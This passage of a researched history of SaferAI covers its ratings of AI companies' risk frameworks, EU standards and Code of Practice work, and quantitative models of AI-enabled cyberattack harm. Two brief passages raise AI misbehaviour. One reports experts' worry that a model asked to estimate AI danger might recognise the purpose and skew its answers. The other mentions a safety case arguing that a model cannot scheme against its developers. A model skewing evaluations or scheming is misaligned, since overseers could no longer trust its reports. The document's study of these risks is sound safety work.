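The paper also scores G42 (24%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

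The 2024 ratings in the first column are not comparable with the others because SaferAI later stopped counting research. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the 2024 ratings as "the same analysis" and reported that Meta had overtaken DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta the first time. Some of Meta's gain is real, since it had published a framework in the meantime, but DeepMind publishes a lot of research, which no longer counted. Anthropic's apparent fall from 44% of the available points to 35% is unreliable for the same reason.

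Small differences in scores mean little, even between the two later editions. Meta scored 33% for risk identification on the July sheet and 23% in the paper. Unless Meta rewrote the relevant passages, the raters changed their minds about them. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score the same passage differently.

Some of the results are too lopsided for this to matter. No company scored above 10% for looking for unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which SaferAI had called the most important part a year earlier. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would get 51% overall, against a median of 18%. It would get 75% in governance, so the companies could improve a great deal there by borrowing from each other. It would get only 28% in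 risk analysis, which OpenAI already has, so OpenAI has nothing left to copy there and somebody has to work out new methods.

### Objections

DeepMind responded that the July edition did not take into account all of the company's safety efforts. That is true, and it affects the ranking. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored companies on a wider range of evidence, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Campos answered that DeepMind does some good safety research but makes few firm commitments. Stelling and colleagues add that a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned, and that counting papers favours companies large enough to write many of them. These are good reasons to score commitments separately, but they don't justify reading the result as a ranking of how safe the companies are, as newspaper readers are likely to do.

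Companies also don't always do what their frameworks promise. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. A draft of its framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained them. The paper reports all this, yet xAI still gets 16%, because the method assumes that companies follow their frameworks. It also gives credit for having a procedure without assessing the procedure's quality, so a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still score well for having one.

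SaferAI's role is also open to criticism, because it wrote the risk management framework that the criteria come from and helped G42 with its policy. G42 came third of twelve, ahead of Meta, DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose the help and print their reasons for every score, so sceptics can check G42's marks. G42 could still have benefited without unfair marking, since a company advised by the examiners will know what they are looking for. SaferAI could fairly answer that the ratings are meant to get companies to write better frameworks. Even so, the results would be easier to trust if someone outside SaferAI marked the companies it advises.

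Semafor noted that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, had reached similar conclusions on the same day. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute scores risk identification using SaferAI's criteria. The overlap is only partial, since the institute's index also covers many other subjects.

A reader of SaferAI's 2024 post objected to the choice of companies, arguing that developers of open models would soon match the leading companies' capabilities and would help people make biological weapons even if every leading company behaved well. The ratings address this only by including Meta, which has released open models. The present method cannot score developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba because they have published no frameworks.

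It is also unclear whether the ratings change what companies do. xAI published a framework after its score of 0, as Campos had hoped, but it had already promised to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, five months before the first ratings. Sixteen companies made that promise at the summit, including most of the others in the paper. Six companies that made the same promise had still not kept it, including Mistral, which had been in the ratings from the start.

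## Standards, the EU Code of Practice and risk models, 2023–2026

A company can ignore a low score more easily than a technical standard that supports a law. CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The Act sets only general risk management requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a standard fills in the details. If the European Commission accepts the standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. ISO and IEC write standards for use worldwide, which companies mostly adopt by choice.

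SaferAI has had people in both bodies. James Gealy, its head of standards, is co-project leader of the European standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a technical specification on benchmarking and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) for advanced language models. Campos took part in both bodies too, and Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos* describes his focus as risk management standards for large language models. These are good positions from which to influence a draft, but standards committees work by agreement among many national delegations and companies, so Gealy's titles don't show how much of SaferAI's thinking the drafts include. It is also uncertain how close either text is to publication.

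### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

SaferAI did not have to negotiate its own framework with anyone. Campos and colleagues published it in February 2025, and its core is a procedure for turning a stated risk tolerance into instructions that engineers can follow:

1. State the tolerance, for example a chance of less than 1% a year of causing $500 million in damage.
2. Choose a measurable sign of danger, a "key risk indicator". This could be the model's score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles.
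3. Choose a measure of protection, a "key control indicator", such as how hard it is to steal the model.
4. Use a risk model to work out how much protection each level of danger requires.
5. If the model reaches the danger level before the protection is ready, put development on hold.

In their fictional example, a model that solves 60% of Cybench needs "security level 3", which Campos has described as able to keep out everyone except states. Any two of the tolerance, the danger level and the protection determine the third. A company with a low tolerance and poor safeguards therefore has to limit what its models can do. Campos and colleagues expected this to be usual, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

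They wanted regulators to set the risk tolerance for AI, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. It allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They thought companies should set their own tolerance, after consulting the public, until regulators did so.

The framework also puts most of this work before the final training run, because good security takes a long time to build. In the Cybench example, leading models solved about 20% of the puzzles in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved close to 60% by the autumn. If the threshold had been real, a company starting from scratch would have had about eight months to reach security level 3.

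But the 60% was made up, and Campos and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet calculate such links reliably. Without step 4, a company can choose whatever numbers suit it for the other steps.

Campos said in August 2025 that SaferAI also "co-wrote" the framework for the company G42, which suggests that it did more than advise on a finished draft. G42 still scored only 24% in the ratings, which means that it adopted only a fraction of what SaferAI recommends, despite working with SaferAI directly.

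### The Paris summit

The framework came out in the same month as the Paris AI summit, which was the deadline for the safety policies that companies had promised in Seoul. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Touzet and Campos called the summit a setback for global risk management. The programme included no follow-up on the companies' promises and sidelined the international scientific report on AI risks. Meanwhile, France announced $112 billion of AI investment, more than twice the sum Campos had worried about in 2022.

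They proposed that Britain and the EU form a "risk management bloc" and present themselves as champions of safe AI. They also proposed that future summits have two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for the technology's public benefits. If that failed, they suggested, governments could create a new forum modelled on early nuclear diplomacy.

The first proposal relied on a generous reading of British policy. Britain had refused to sign the summit declaration, partly because it found the text too vague on global governance, and Touzet and Campos took this as a sign that it might defend the safety focus of the first summit. But a country can also refuse to sign because it doesn't want to be constrained. The nuclear comparison partly supports the French approach. By their account, the 1955 Geneva conference got rival governments talking by concentrating on civilian uses, and cooperation on safety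 followed. The Paris summit had also concentrated on benefits, but it lacked Geneva's technical exchange between government experts, which is probably the better part of the precedent to copy.

### The Code of Practice

The summit produced no binding rules, but the EU was already drafting guidance with legal weight. The Code of Practice tells developers of general-purpose AI how they can comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models, starting at 10^25 computing operations in training, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Campos described ten months of work, four drafts and more than ten workshops with developers. Most large Western companies had signed the code, but Meta had not.

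A signatory must examine four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. It must describe how each harm could happen, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The estimate can be a range, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses the model to kill more than a thousand people. The Code also requires signatories to name an executive for each risk, report to the EU's AI Office on each new model, and report serious incidents.

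Much of this resembles SaferAI's framework, which Campos said the Code had largely improved upon. SaferAI may have shaped the text, but the resemblance is poor evidence of that, because both documents use practices common in industries such as finance and aviation, including named risk owners and internal auditors. Campos credited the Code to the nine experts who chaired the drafting, and the extent of SaferAI's contribution is uncertain.

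He acknowledged the gaps. Protection for whistleblowers was in the first three drafts but was missing from the last, and he thought this was probably because a large company objected. He also wanted more public disclosure and suggested that other countries could require it.

Campos expected visible effects by mid-2026. His rough guess was that companies would have to be fulfilling 75% of the commitments by then, though he doubted the security requirement would be ready. Outsiders can't easily check this because the full reports go to the AI Office, and Campos thought companies would keep their risk estimates out of the public summaries to avoid bad publicity.

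The Code asks for "state of the art" methods, and Campos hoped this would help researchers get their methods adopted by the companies. He expected that if someone developed a better method, the AI Office would notice and might require companies to use it within 8 to 12 months. His forecast has not held up well in risk modelling, SaferAI's own specialty. Thirteen months after he spoke, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art was, and the Code does not define it. It is hard for the AI Office to require the best method while specialists disagree about which one that is.

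### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

SaferAI had a candidate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to supply the missing step of the framework for one type of risk. They worked as follows:

1. They combined types of attacker, target and method into nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.
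2. They split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success.
3. They estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. They matched each factor with a test of AI ability, either Cybench or BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. They asked experts how the factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task in the test.
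6. They drew random values from the experts' ranges, multiplied the factors and repeated this many times to get a distribution of yearly harm.

One scenario involves criminal groups of around ten people who break into medium-sized companies, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. To count these groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 gangs and individuals who rent ransomware. They narrowed these to an estimated 200 groups of the right kind, then to 80 that targeted companies of this size, 32 that both stole and encrypted data, and about 10 that got in through software vulnerabilities. Some of these proportions come from industry reports and others are assumptions.

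The chance of success is a product too, because the attackers have to complete every step. Murray and colleagues gave them a 90% chance of collecting the data, 90% of keeping contact with their malware and 80% of doing the final damage. These three steps alone reduce the chance of success to 65%, and all the steps together reduce it to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery.

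The first column below is their estimate without AI. The second uses invented numbers to show what modest help from AI would do.

| | Without AI | With AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 220 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 8% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Expected harm each year | $102 million | $169 million |

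No factor rises by more than 25%, but the total rises by 65% because the increases multiply (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.25 = 1.65). Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the increases, which add up, to see which factor matters most. In this invented example, the better chance of success accounts for 45% of the rise, the extra groups for 36% and the extra attempts for 19%.

They also checked the estimate without AI against real-world figures. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these groups, they would collect about $600 million a year, and one published figure for 2024 was $813 million. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in the model, so the check provides little evidence about the rest.

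### Where the AI numbers come from

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached estimated the effect of AI for the ransomware scenario. With ten factors and five tasks for each test, every expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a lowest and highest plausible value and a level of confidence. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. The process took weeks or months.

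Murray and colleagues did not repeat that process for all nine scenarios. For the others, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They also tried the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps also multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

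In the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The estimates rose further with an AI that could solve every task in the tests.

The count of seven is less reliable than it seems because it depends on the simulated experts. In the two other scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm went down. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, leaving out some of the very costly cases, and this lowers the average even if AI changes nothing. They also sometimes predicted less harm from an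 AI that could do harder tasks, although the instructions said it could do all the easier ones too. The human experts also had lapses, including one who gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

Some of the tests are also poorly suited to what they are used to predict. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to predict how ransom negotiations would go, reasoning that it includes cryptography and that better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. They admitted the match was poor and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

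The models leave out safeguards, which is their most important omission for SaferAI's framework. They assume that every attacker has full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets around the protections. In the invented example, AI adds $67 million of harm a year. If the tolerance for added harm were $7 million, the safeguards would have to keep the AI's help from about nine attackers in ten. The framework calls for calculating the required level of protection from a tolerance in this way, but so far the models estimate only the danger, not the effect of safeguards.

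### What the specialists doubted

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts on this kind of modelling. Four of the paper's eleven authors, including Murray and Papadatos, were from SaferAI, so the doubts in it came partly from SaferAI.

One concerned treating the factors as independent. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose it is equally likely to help with both steps, so that each succeeds 90% of the time, or with neither, so that each succeeds 10% of the time. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the correct chance that both succeed is (81% + 1%) / 2 = 41%. SaferAI's method reduces this problem by estimating each step's chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, and by tying the estimates to test scores, but it probably doesn't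 remove it. Modelling every connection would be a lot of work, since ten factors form 45 pairs.

The participants also worried about using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems, because a capable model might recognise what the estimates were for and skew its answers. Human experts would be better, but few people know both AI and the relevant type of attack well. The baseline is also getting harder to measure, because as criminals adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with.

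The results are also hard to check. A flood model can be compared with past floods, but the catastrophes that matter here have not happened, and the models are meant to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by giving novice hackers access to an AI and comparing their improvement with the experts' predictions. They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the estimates of total harm differ but every model shows the same safeguard helping most, a company can still use that result.

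The strongest objection to SaferAI's plan is that its nine scenarios leave out most of the ways to cause harm, so their sum is at best a lower bound on the risk. That is enough for deciding which defence to improve first, but a company that wants to show its risk is below a tolerance needs an upper bound. Adding scenarios will not provide one unless somebody can show that the list is nearly complete. At least for now, the models are therefore more useful to people defending computer networks than to a regulator deciding whether to allow a release.

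The participants also thought that an organisation should not audit a developer it has provided services to. SaferAI came close to doing this with G42, though rating a published document is less than an audit.

### After Campos

Campos was still running SaferAI in August 2025. By May 2026, his OECD profile listed him as its founder and a board member, without an executive title. He seems to have left his executive role in between, but the exact date and the reason are uncertain.

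It is also unclear who succeeded Campos. Papadatos is the obvious candidate, but his title of managing director doesn't confirm it, because he already held that title while Campos was in charge. He has remained central to the work and is an author of all three publications that SaferAI's website lists from July to September 2026.

Papadatos, Murray, Jakub Kryś and Jack Kengott listed SaferAI as their affiliation in the September paper. The full staff at the end of 2026 is harder to establish because SaferAI also publishes with outsiders, such as Sean Fillingham, an independent researcher who worked on two of the three publications.

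The other two publications are a risk evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese language model, and the lessons from an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. In this case, DeepMind argued that its model could not scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers. Both projects are close to auditing, which SaferAI set out to do in 2022.
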